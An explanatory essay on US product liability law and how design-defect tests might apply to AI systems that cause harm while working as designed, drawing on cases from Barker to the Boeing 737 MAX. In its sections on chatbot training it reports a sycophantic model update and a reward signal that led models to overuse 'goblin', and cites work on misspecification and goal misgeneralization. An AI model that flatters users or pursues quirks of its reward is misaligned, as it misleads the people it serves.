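# Liability when an AI system causes harm while working as designed

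## Defects in product law and what counts as the design of a trained system

Product liability law governs when manufacturers and sellers must pay for injuries that their products cause. In the United States it is mostly state law, which judges have built up case by case. Most states apply some form of strict liability, under which an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless but does have to prove that the product was defective. Proving a defect is often simple when a part has snapped. It is harder when the product did what its maker planned and still hurt somebody, and harder still when the product is an AI system, because much of what the system does comes from training and was never written down by an engineer. American courts are now deciding such cases about driver-assistance software, social media feeds and chatbots, using tests that earlier judges developed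 for cars and machinery.

Two brake problems show the difference between a product that departs from its design and one whose design is at fault. In June 2025 Honda recalled 259,033 cars in the United States. The road-safety regulator's recall letter, NHTSA's *Brake Pedal May Shift Out of Position/FMVSS 108 & 135* (2025), gives the cause as a badly secured pivot pin, which could let the brake pedal slide out of place. Honda estimated that one per cent of the cars had this departure from the design, according to Motor1's *The Pedal Could Shift Out of Position*. The Tesla Model 3 that the testing organisation Consumer Reports drove in 2018 matched its design, but it took 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, 7 feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup. About a week after the test results appeared, Tesla sent out new antilock brake software over the air, and the car then stopped in 133 feet without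 any parts being replaced.

### The three types of defect

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of case law called Restatements, and state courts often adopt their wording. Its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, from 1998, divides defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects. Judge Porter (2026) quotes the definitions of the first two in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, a federal appeal about an airbag. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the maker's failure to adopt it left the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect when its instructions or warnings are inadequate. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based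 agentic systems* (2025) describes warnings as the answer to hidden risks that a maker cannot remove through design, and points out that design and warning defects affect every unit on the market, unlike a manufacturing defect such as a loose pin.

A manufacturing claim compares the product with the maker's own design. A car that matches its design has no manufacturing defect, however bad the design may be. Somebody hurt by a product that worked as designed can therefore claim only that the design was too dangerous or that the maker should have warned people about the danger. The injury alone proves neither. A torts textbook on Open Casebook gives the example of Thomas Jenner, who drove into a bicycle shop when there was no reason to think anything was wrong with the car.

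Courts mostly use one of two tests to judge a design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, judged against feasible alternatives. The Tesla update is an example of a feasible alternative, since the safer version needed no new hardware and the company had it ready within days.

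### How strict the liability is

In a negligence case the court decides whether the maker took reasonable care, while in a strict liability case it examines the product itself. The difference matters for Honda's pin because, under strict liability, a manufacturer with excellent inspections is still liable for the one defective pedal they missed.

Strict liability is much closer to negligence for design defects than for manufacturing defects. The Restatement's definition of a design defect uses the negligence terms "foreseeable", "reasonable" and "not reasonably safe". The early supporters of strict liability had manufacturing defects in mind, and American courts drew a clear line between the two types only in the late 1960s. By the early 1980s, design claims made up most of the litigation. A court can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the product with the maker's own plan, without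 second-guessing anyone's decisions. In a design case it has to judge the plan itself, and because every plan gives up some safety for lower cost or greater usefulness, the court must decide whether that trade-off was sensible.

Some critics think that design-defect law has drifted past negligence to a more restrictive standard. *Constructing a Roof Before the Foundation Is Prepared*, an attack on the Restatement's design rule, calls it a wish list from American manufacturers and "something more restrictive than negligence". The critics object mainly to how the rule treats alternative designs. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, another teaching text, explains that the Restatement appears to require the injured person to show an alternative design, rather than treating it as one kind of evidence among others. That is a real burden, but state courts are free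 to reject the rule, and the consumer-expectations test does not require an alternative design.

Design-defect law also keeps some elements of strict liability. The Restatement's wording covers an alternative design that a "predecessor in the commercial chain" could have adopted, so a shop can be liable for a design it had no part in. Because the court examines the product, a record of diligent work is a weaker defence than it would be in negligence. Such a record may therefore not protect an AI developer that ran every test it could think of but still released a dangerous model.

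### The malfunction inference

Ordinarily the injured person must identify a specific defect. Section 3 of the Restatement makes an exception, called the malfunction theory. A jury may infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and if causes other than a defect present at the time of sale do not fully account for it. This rule looks promising for AI cases because AI systems are opaque and the injured person would not have to find the exact fault.

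The malfunction theory is narrow, as the airbag case shows. Millentine Coates said that the airbags of a 2002 Ford Explorer went off without cause on a highway in the US Virgin Islands in 2016, and that she then crashed into a hillside. The car's control module had recorded neither the crash nor the deployment. Her expert recommended taking the module apart, but nobody did. Porter traced the malfunction theory to *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a negligence doctrine that grew from an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The warehouse owner had control of the barrel, but Ford had given up control of the Explorer fourteen years before the crash, so a jury would have to infer both that a defect existed and that it was there at the sale. Other courts disagree about whether a plaintiff who still has the product can rely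 on this inference. Porter's court held that she cannot, predicting that the Virgin Islands' own courts would rule the same way. It added that the evidence was too thin in any case, because the car had been through three owners, several accidents and more than 93,000 miles.

Some claimants could get round the obstacle of a surviving product, but the inference of a defect also starts from a malfunction, which is a deeper problem for AI cases. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) recommends the doctrine for AI that does not work, because courts have applied it where a product "fails to perform its manifestly intended function". An airbag that fires on an empty road fits that description, but a chatbot that keeps a lonely user in fluent, agreeable conversation for six hours is performing its function well. Disclosure of a risk can also hinder a claim. *A Bridge Too Far* (2021), a note by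 the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports a ruling that rejected the malfunction theory because the alleged failure was a known risk of the product. A developer that publishes its model's known failings may therefore gain some protection, although the same list would help to prove that it foresaw the harm.

A person injured by an AI system that worked as designed usually has to challenge its design or its warnings. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general tort law is ready for AI and needs no new statutes. Whether that is true of design claims depends a good deal on what a court counts as the design.

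### How developers make a chatbot

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer assembles an enormous body of text, builds a neural network (billions of adjustable numbers) and trains it to predict the next token, or fragment of text. People choose the text, the structure of the network and the objective. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, calls next-token prediction a "human-chosen proxy", since the developer wants a system that can use language and predicting text is a good way to get one. The knowledge, turns of phrase and prejudices that the network picks up emerge from training and are not chosen in the same sense.

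The result, known as a base model, continues text but does not behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training that follows. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote it after withdrawing an update that had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The developer first fine-tunes the base model on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward signal. OpenAI uses many of these signals, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and gives each a weight. The developer explicitly chooses the signals and weights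 but does not explicitly choose what the model learns from them, and OpenAI remarks that each signal "has its quirks".

Written behaviour rules also influence training. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec and sets the reward signals partly by whether answers agree with them. The rules work more like a marking guide than like code that the model executes. The developer trains the model towards them and hopes that it learns to follow them closely enough. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the rules 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent.

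The remaining layers sit around the trained model. A system prompt is text that the company places before the user's first message to set the model's role and manner. Filters are separate programs that check messages and block some of them. The app adds features such as a memory of earlier conversations or a menu of personalities. The company chooses all of these explicitly and can change them without retraining the model. But a system prompt only influences the model, and training determines how the model responds to it.

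Developers can choose how to train a model without choosing the behaviour that results, as a harmless episode at OpenAI shows. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began putting goblins into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. A personality called "Nerdy", which users could select, produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". Its system prompt called for playful language, and the reward signal meant to encourage that style during training favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The habit then appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt, and some of these went back into the training data as examples. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so it resorted to instructing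 the model in its coding tool, Codex, not to mention the creatures. People at OpenAI had decided on the personality, the prompt, the reward and the reuse of the data, but nobody had decided that the models should talk about goblins.

Hilbert bases responsibility on the company's decisions. He compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The company does not choose how any roll lands, but it shapes the odds, and it is responsible for how it shaped them if a category of harmful rolls was foreseeable. This is a good answer to a developer who pleads that the output was unpredictable, but it is less help in identifying the defect. If every output results from human choices, the harmless ones do too, and a court still has to decide which choice was wrong and what should have replaced it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), which covers systems built with reinforcement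 learning, predicts that liability claims will depend on the kinds of feedback developers build in, but warns that a decision by such a system often cannot be traced to any particular point in its training.

### What "as designed" can mean

AI researchers have names for the distinctions that the goblins illustrate. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) separates the ideal objective ("wishes"), which is the good behaviour the designers have in mind; the design objective ("blueprint"), which they use to build the system; and the revealed objective ("behaviour"), which best describes what happens. A claim that a chatbot worked as designed might therefore mean that it did what its maker intended, that it did what training rewarded, or merely that it behaved as this model does, with no fault in the servers or the code.

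A trained system's specification can differ from what its designer intended, and its behaviour can differ from the specification. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls the first gap "misspecification", and counts the training environment and the training algorithm as part of the specification along with the reward. A reward for playfulness that gives extra credit for goblins is a small misspecification. The second gap looks like the reason goblins also appeared where the Nerdy reward had never applied. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is about far larger dangers, likewise notes that a system can carry out its task effectively and still produce what its designers sought to avoid, so investigators have to trace a failure to the specification, the learning or the execution before they blame the objective.

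The choice of meaning could change which type of defect a court finds. If the court took the written behaviour rules as the "intended design", every answer that broke them would depart from that design and so count as a manufacturing defect, however much care the developer had taken. On OpenAI's figures, even the best-scoring model fell short about 11 per cent of the time. Claimants would like this reading, but it fits trained models badly. An engineering drawing fixes the shape of a part, so one pin can be wrong while the next is right. Behaviour rules do not fix the numbers inside a model, and everyone who uses the same version gets the same numbers, even though the answers vary between conversations. The law has always treated a danger that every copy shares as a matter of design.

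If the design is instead the blueprint, meaning the data, the rewards and their weights, and the prompts and filters around the model, then a claimant who needs a reasonable alternative can look for one there, which might be a different weighting or a stricter filter. A court could also compare the system's behaviour with what users expect, which requires much less knowledge of how the model came to behave that way. Finding a fault in the blueprint takes a lot of work, even for the developer. OpenAI first saw the goblins clearly in November and did not find the cause until after it had launched GPT-5.4 some months later, even though it had its own training records and staff. An injured user has neither, which is why Hilbert would have courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm and leave the developer to prove otherwise.

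## Barker, Soule and the two tests for a defective design

A court needs a standard for deciding whether a design is defective, whether it examines the product's blueprint or its behaviour. California's Supreme Court set out two such standards in 1978, in a case about a construction machine. American courts still disagree about which one to prefer and what each side should have to prove.

### The loader in Barker

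In August 1970 Ray Barker was working on a building site at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The regular operator of the site's high-lift loader, a 17,050-pound machine like a very large forklift, called in sick. The operator later testified that the ground was too steep for the loader, that the job needed a crane and that he had been frightened to do it. Barker took over, though he had driven the loader only a few times. He was raising a load of lumber towards the second storey when his co-workers saw it begin to tip and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a piece of falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away.

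Barker's case rested mostly on what the loader lacked. His experts said it should have had outriggers (arms that reach out to the ground and steady a machine), a roll bar, seat belts, an automatic lock on the lever that kept the load level, and a "park" position in the transmission. Experts for the manufacturer, Lull, replied that outriggers would have turned the loader into a crane, that a seat belt would have slowed down an operator who had to get out quickly, and that nobody made a transmission with a park position for this kind of vehicle. The defence conceded that a competitor sold outriggers as an option on a taller loader.

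The jury found for Lull by ten votes to two. The California Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had told the jurors that a design was defective only if it was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". Tobriner explained in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978) that jurors could have taken this to mean that the loader had to be more dangerous than the average buyer expected. They could also have excused Lull because it never intended a novice to drive the machine, even if it could foresee that one would.

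The court replaced the instruction with two alternative tests, and an injured person needs to win on only one. Under the consumer-expectations test, the injured person must prove that the product fell short of those expectations. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls the risk-benefit test, the injured person must prove only that the design caused the injury. The maker is then liable unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was mechanically feasible, what that design would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users.

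Tobriner described consumer expectations as a minimum standard of safety. A product that falls below them is defective, but one that meets them can still fail the risk-benefit test. Without that second test, a maker could escape liability because the public already thought badly of its product or because the danger was obvious. The court had refused to let an obvious danger rule out liability in 1972, when it allowed a claim over a power mower with an unguarded hole that any buyer could have noticed.

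The boldest part of the decision was shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer. In most civil cases the person who sues has to persuade the jury, and loses if the jurors cannot make up their minds. Under the risk-benefit test, once Barker had shown that the design caused his injury, Lull would lose if the jurors could not decide whether the loader's benefits outweighed its risks. Tobriner justified this by pointing out that manufacturers have most of the evidence about the feasibility and cost of other designs. AI developers likewise have most of the evidence about how else their systems could have been designed, and at what cost.

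California's trial lawyers, who supported Barker, objected that weighing costs against risks would bring negligence back into strict liability. Tobriner replied that this weighing is unavoidable in many design cases. For example, moving a car's fuel tank might prevent the explosion that hurt one passenger but make more common kinds of crash worse. He thought the test still differed from negligence, because the burden of proof had moved and jurors would judge the product itself, with the benefit of hindsight. The court left open whether a product can be defective when nobody could have made it any safer.

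### Everyday experience and the Camaro in Soule

Sixteen years later the same court limited the consumer-expectations test. Terri Soule was driving a 1982 Chevrolet Camaro through light rain in January 1984 when an oncoming Datsun skidded into it near the left front wheel. The impact tore loose the bracket that held the wheel assembly to the frame. The wheel collapsed backwards and hit the floorboard from below, crumpling it upwards under the pedals. Soule broke both ankles, and a surgeon later had to fuse one.

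She sued General Motors (GM) over a bad weld, which would be a manufacturing defect, and over the design of the bracket and frame, which did not limit how far the wheel could travel once the bracket failed. Her experts preferred the layout of the Ford Mustang, which limited that travel. GM's experts answered that the Mustang was not distinctly safer across all the crashes a car might have, and that a more recent Ford had adopted the Camaro's layout. They also argued that Soule had not been wearing a seat belt and that her forward motion had broken her ankles before the floor gave way. The trial judge instructed the jury on both tests, and the jury awarded her $1.65 million.

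In *Soule v. General Motors Corp*, Baxter (1994) held that the jurors should not have heard the consumer-expectations test. Jurors may use that test only where the everyday experience of a product's users lets them conclude that the design fell below a minimum level of safety. Ordinary drivers do not know how a bracket and frame should hold up in an angled collision at a disputed speed, so in such a case the judge must give the jury only the risk-benefit test. Soule still kept her damages, because both sides had argued the case through experts on risks and benefits and the court thought it very unlikely that the jury had relied on anything else.

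The everyday test still covers cases like that of a bus passenger who was thrown from her seat on a sharp turn and said that there should have been a grab bar within reach. She called no expert and showed the jury photographs of the bus's interior. In 1982 the California Supreme Court held that this was enough, since jurors know what riding on a bus is like. Under Baxter's rule, a claimant in such a case may not call an expert to say what consumers expect, and the manufacturer may not respond with expert evidence that its design was a sensible compromise. The test is therefore much cheaper for the claimant and much riskier for the manufacturer, so the judge's decision on whether the jury may use it can matter as much as anything else in the trial.

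GM wanted the court to abolish the consumer expectations test. It argued that consumer expectations are impossible to define, unstable and often unreasonable, and that consumers know little about how safe a complex product can be. It also argued that jurors would concentrate on one part and one victim and forget the other people the design has to protect. Baxter thought that confining the test to everyday experience met most of these concerns. He also refused to exclude complex products altogether, because the test depends on whether ordinary users can judge the way the product failed, and even a complex product can fail in a very simple way.

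That distinction could help people injured by trained systems. A juror who uses a chatbot every week may feel able to say what it should never tell a child, even though hardly anyone outside the industry could say how a developer should weight its reward signals. A developer would answer that the public has had little time to form settled expectations of chatbots, and that the real dispute is about how to train a model. Both arguments fit the wording of the rule, so the outcome would depend largely on how the judge described the failure.

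### The demand for an alternative design

The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement went further than GM had managed to. Section 2(b) defines a design defect by reference to a reasonable alternative design. In an ordinary case the claimant has to prove that there was one, whereas California had placed the burden on the manufacturer. The Restatement also reduces consumer expectations from a separate test to one factor in comparing the designs. The other factors include the likelihood and size of the risk, the product's warnings, and the effects of the alternative on safety, cost, usefulness, lifespan and appearance.

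The best argument for this rule is that jurors need something to compare the product with. Zarella (2016), concurring in *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, a Connecticut cigarette case, points out that jurors can settle a manufacturing claim by comparing the product with the maker's own plan, but have no such comparison for a design claim. No product is completely safe, and he thinks jurors who see only the injury may condemn an entire product line without knowing whether anyone could have made it safer at a tolerable price. If a claimant says the engineers chose the wrong design, it seems fair to ask which design they should have chosen.

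Zarella was just as critical of consumer expectations. Buyers often have no meaningful idea how safely a product should perform, they disagree with one another, and some expect more than any manufacturer can deliver. The problem is worse with new products, where attitudes have not settled. He quoted a California decision noting that airbag deployment is "quite fortunately" not part of the public's everyday experience.

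Several state supreme courts, including those of Connecticut, Kansas, Missouri and Pennsylvania, have refused to require plaintiffs to prove an alternative design. Florida's supreme court also refused, in the case of William Aubin. He supervised construction work in Sarasota between 1972 and 1974 and breathed in dust from wall and ceiling compounds that he did not know contained asbestos. In 2008 doctors diagnosed him with an incurable cancer of the lining of the abdomen. Union Carbide had supplied some of the asbestos. It spun the material in a centrifuge to separate the fibres, and claimed in its marketing that this made it go twice as far as other commercial types.

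Aubin's lawyer told the trial judge that Aubin did not have to propose another design, and offered none. The jury found for Aubin, and the judge entered judgment against Union Carbide for $6,624,150, after reductions for settlements and other companies' share of the blame. An appeal court overturned the judgment, holding, among other things, that the trial judge should have applied the Restatement's rule. *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (Pariente, 2015) restored the judgment.

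Her opinion contains a strong defence of consumer expectations. Manufacturers spend heavily to shape what the public believes about their products, and people buy because of those beliefs, so it is reasonable to hold manufacturers to the expectations they helped create. This argument applies with some force to a company that markets its chatbot as a friend or a tutor. The European Union also bases its liability law on a single test of expected safety, though American judges rarely look to European law for support.

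Pariente also collected the objections to section 2(b). The Wisconsin Supreme Court had complained in 2001 that it made strict liability harder to prove than negligence, because the claimant had to show an alternative design in addition to everything a negligence claim requires. Pennsylvania's court worried that the rule would in effect exempt some products from liability in advance, such as novel ones with no alternative. The Kansas court cited a law professor who thought that the cost of developing an alternative would make small cases economically impossible. For someone suing over a language model, developing one could mean paying experts to retrain or imitate a system that was very expensive to build.

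The number of states on each side depends on what one counts. Zarella relied on writers who report that the vast majority of courts prefer to weigh risks and benefits, and that courts increasingly consider proof of an alternative design necessary in most design cases. Pariente relied on a 1996 survey that found only three states had made an alternative design an absolute requirement through court decisions, and five by statute. A court can weigh risks and benefits, and find an alternative design very persuasive, without dismissing every claim that lacks one.

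Florida is less committed to consumer expectations than the result for Aubin suggests. Pariente allowed claimants to offer evidence of a safer design, and manufacturers to argue that none existed or that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The state's standard jury instructions already contained both tests, and her court did not change them. In 2020 a Florida appeal court let a trial judge give the jury only the risk-utility test in a case about a complex medical device, according to a note by Faegre Drinker (2020). The choice of test was therefore still open to argument when the state's tests were applied to driver-assistance software in Benavides v. Tesla.

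### The comparison as a formula

The risk-utility comparison is easier to follow as an inequality. A design looks defective when

**(p₀ − p₁) × L > C + U**

Here p₀ is the chance that one unit of the existing design causes the injury during its lifetime, and p₁ is the same chance with the alternative design. L is the loss when the injury happens, C is the extra cost per unit of the alternative, and U is the value of whatever the alternative gives up, including any new dangers it creates. The left side is the average harm per unit that the alternative would prevent, and the right side is its extra cost plus the value of what it gives up. Courts do not require jurors to assign numbers, but the terms match the factors that the California Supreme Court listed in 1978, except for mechanical feasibility, which determines whether there is an alternative to evaluate.

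The Ford Pinto litigation provides real figures for part of it. In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled in the middle lane of a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind. The impact pushed the fuel tank onto a flange or bolt on the rear axle housing, and the car filled with burning petrol. Gray died a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns to his face and entire body.

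Tamura (1981), in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, listed what it would have cost to protect the tank. Side members and cross members to stiffen the rear would have cost $4.20, a smooth axle housing $2.10, a better bumper $2.60 and eight more inches of crushable space $6.40. Together they would have added $15.30 to the cost of a car that Ford planned to sell for no more than $2,000. L can be the compensatory damages the jury awarded for this crash, which were $2,516,000 to Grimshaw and $559,680 to Gray's family, or $3,075,680 in total. The table sets U at zero for now and shows how many cars each change could be fitted to and still pay for itself by preventing one such crash.

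| Change to the Pinto | Cost per car | Safe in a rear impact up to | Pays for itself if it prevents one such crash in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffer rear, smooth axle, better bumper, more crush space | $15.30 | 34–38 mph | about 201,000 cars |
| The same, with a nylon bladder inside the tank | $20.55–$23.30 | 40–45 mph | about 132,000–150,000 cars |
| Tank above the rear axle, with a protective barrier | $9.95 | 50 mph or more | about 309,000 cars |

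On these figures, fitting the $15.30 package to a million Pintos would have cost $15.3 million, and preventing five crashes as bad as this one would have justified it. The result depends heavily on L, the size of the loss. If the typical loss were the amount awarded to Gray's family, the package would have to prevent one death for about every 37,000 cars to be justified. The bladder's cost of $5.25 to $8 must also be justified separately, because the bladder would help only in crashes that the cheaper package would not have made safe.

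The cheapest change in the table is also the safest, which shows why U cannot really be zero. Ford put the tank behind the axle because the Pinto's styling, which came before its engineering, required it. A full calculation would include the value of that styling and of any luggage space or extra weight involved. Jurors who apply the test honestly have to give styling some value, though it may not seem worth much next to a burned child.

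The formula lacks the number of crashes each change would have prevented. Ford offered statistics from the Washington State Patrol to show that people in Pintos were no more likely than people in other cars to be killed or injured by fire. The trial judge excluded them, and Tamura agreed, because the study covered few Pinto fires, the field reports behind it were unreliable, and Ford had modified the car substantially from 1973. The figures for costs and safe speeds also call for some caution, because an appeal court reads the evidence in the way most favourable to the side that won at trial.

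The jury in the case did not make a calculation like this. The trial was almost over when the California Supreme Court announced its two tests, so the jurors heard only about consumer expectations. Ford pointed out in its appeal that the trial judge had also excluded the Grush-Saunby report from evidence. That report is usually identified as the Ford memo that, in the popular story of the Pinto, put a price on human lives. Tamura answered that other documents showed Ford delaying safety features to save money, and that Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, had testified that the company weighed deaths and injuries against profits.

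That testimony helped to support punitive damages, which the jury set at $125 million and the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Under the risk-utility test, jurors compare the cost of a safety feature with the injuries it would prevent, but a conscientious manufacturer that writes down the same comparison may give the plaintiff its strongest evidence. Legally, Ford was punished for knowingly selling a dangerous car when cheap repairs were available, not for comparing costs with injuries. An AI company that measures a harmful behavior in its model and releases the model anyway could expect a similar argument.

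The formula would be harder to apply to a trained system because the effects of a design change are harder to measure. Ford could crash a Pinto with a bladder in its tank and see whether it leaked. A developer that changes a reward signal has to train the new version and test it over a huge range of conversations to estimate p₁. The change may also alter behaviour unrelated to the injury, which makes U hard to estimate too. Filters and system prompts are easier to compare because the developer can switch them on and off without changing the model.

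### What other manufacturers do, and what was possible

Ford also wanted the jury to compare the Pinto's quality with the average for other cars of its time. Tamura held that industry custom was irrelevant in a strict liability case, since a whole industry can be careless at once. Under that 1981 ruling, a chatbot company could not defend a flattering model by showing that its competitors' models were just as flattering.

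Custom is different from the state of the art, which means what engineers knew how to build at the time. Evidence of the state of the art is admissible under either version of the risk-utility test because it bears directly on whether an alternative design was feasible. The trial judge in Barker had instructed jurors to assess the danger by the state of the art at the time of the design, and Tobriner expressly gave no opinion on that part of the instruction. Under the Restatement, a manufacturer normally wins if no reasonable alternative existed. The main exception is for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, one so dangerous and of so little use that no rational person who knew the facts would choose to use it.

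If nobody yet knows how to train a certain danger out of a model, the Restatement's rule would protect the developer in most cases. A claimant could reply that the developer had an alternative outside the model, such as a filter or an age limit. The consumer expectations test would not protect the developer in the same way, because a product can fall short of what its users expect even when nobody can make a better one.

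### A cigarette designed to be addictive

In the early 1970s the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds was dissatisfied with its Salem menthol cigarettes because nearly half of Salem smokers were light smokers. Its researchers knew that smokers needed between five and eight milligrams of nicotine a day to stay addicted, and that nicotine in its "free" form reached the brain faster. The company added ammonia compounds to produce more free nicotine. It had also cut the nicotine each cigarette delivered from 3.1 milligrams in 1956 to 1.3, so a smoker who could once have stayed addicted on two or three cigarettes a day now needed about four to six, and took in more tar with each one.

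Barbara Izzarelli began smoking Salems when she was about twelve and was soon smoking two to three packs a day. At 36 she had cancer of the larynx, and surgeons had to remove her larynx. The jury found R.J. Reynolds 58 per cent responsible and Izzarelli 42 per cent. The judge reduced her compensation by her share of responsibility and awarded her $7,982,250. In *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, McDonald (2016) recounts the facts as the jury could reasonably have found them.

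Izzarelli's complaint was that the cigarettes had done exactly what R.J. Reynolds wanted them to do. The company asked for the ordinary consumer-expectations test, under which consumers' knowledge of the danger would have been its defence. It argued that everybody had known since at least the 1960s that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, and that every pack carried a warning. It also relied on a comment in the 1965 Restatement that "good tobacco" is not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful.

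The most serious weakness of the consumer expectations test, when a court uses it alone, is that the worse a product's reputation, the less the public expects of it and the harder it becomes to prove a defect. Pariente notes that tobacco manufacturers have themselves asked for the test, though she takes this as a sign that it does not inherently favour either side. AI companies could similarly use their warnings that chatbots invent facts or flatter people to argue that consumers expect this behaviour, especially once it becomes common knowledge.

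McDonald rejected the defence. He held that the "modified" consumer-expectations test was the main one of Connecticut's two tests, and the only one that applied to Izzarelli's claim. Despite its name, this test is a form of risk-utility weighing in which consumer expectations are only one factor, so an obvious danger does not automatically defeat a claim. A 12-year-old's understanding of the danger would have been a poor guide to the design anyway, as the trial court had observed when it noted that beginning smokers are often minors.

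Zarella agreed with that result but wanted Connecticut to adopt the newer Restatement's rule on alternative designs. His colleagues on the Connecticut Supreme Court declined to do so "at this time" in *Bifolck v. Philip Morris, Inc.*, another tobacco case, in December 2016. They kept strict liability under the older Restatement with "modest refinements", a phrase quoted in *In a Sweeping Decision That Refines Existing Tort Law* (2017), an alert from the law firm Shipman & Goodwin. Izzarelli could probably have satisfied the stricter rule Zarella wanted, because Salems contained 15 to 19 milligrams of tar when R.J. Reynolds was able to make a cigarette with one milligram or less. Two of the company's brands contained only two milligrams in 1973.

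## Boeing 737 MAX: flight software that followed its specification

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft dived and crashed within five months of each other while their flight software was doing what Boeing had specified. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 157. Unlike R.J. Reynolds, which wanted its cigarettes to be addictive, nobody at Boeing wanted this result. Engineers wrote the software by hand, so the case shows how the two design tests work when a claimant can find out what the maker chose.

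### What MCAS did

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It kept the basic 737 design, whose engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so it had to mount the new, larger engines further forward and higher. At steep angles their thrust tended to push the nose up, and in one test manoeuvre the control column slackened where the rules required a smooth force. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. When that did not solve the problem, it turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. This history comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting some 600,000 pages of records.

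The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the rule MCAS followed. It activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, rose above a threshold that varied with speed. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and moved the stabiliser back once the angle had fallen below the threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

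Each MAX had two sensors to measure the angle, one on either side of the nose. MCAS used only one at a time and alternated between them from flight to flight.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds, pushing the nose down. The pilots brought the nose back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. After a short break while the flaps were out, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots' last few corrections did not fully reverse the movement. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. That crew apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling back to hold it level.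 About half a minute before the crash, the motor seems to have been reconnected, and MCAS made a final nose-down movement.

A sensor gave false readings on each flight, but the software worked as specified. If the wing really had met the air at 74.5 degrees, pushing the nose down would have been the right response.

### One sensor and a larger movement

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, had limited power and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and a pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick. The first version for the MAX was also fairly weak. It worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised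 the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as much. The limit applied to each activation, so a series of activations could move the stabiliser much further.

Boeing's hazard rating explains why it accepted a single sensor. A manufacturer rates each possible failure by how severe its consequences could be, and the rating determines how much protection the design must have. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it did not have to add a backup. Boeing left the rating unchanged after pilots tried the stronger version of MCAS in a simulator.

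The probability analysis had a similar weakness. AirInsight, an aviation website, reproduces the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing treated the loss of one sensor and a false reading as independent events and judged the combination beyond "extremely improbable". That analysis was good enough for the system that supplies the pilots' air data, but one false reading was enough to make MCAS go wrong. Such readings were also foreseeable. The House Committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

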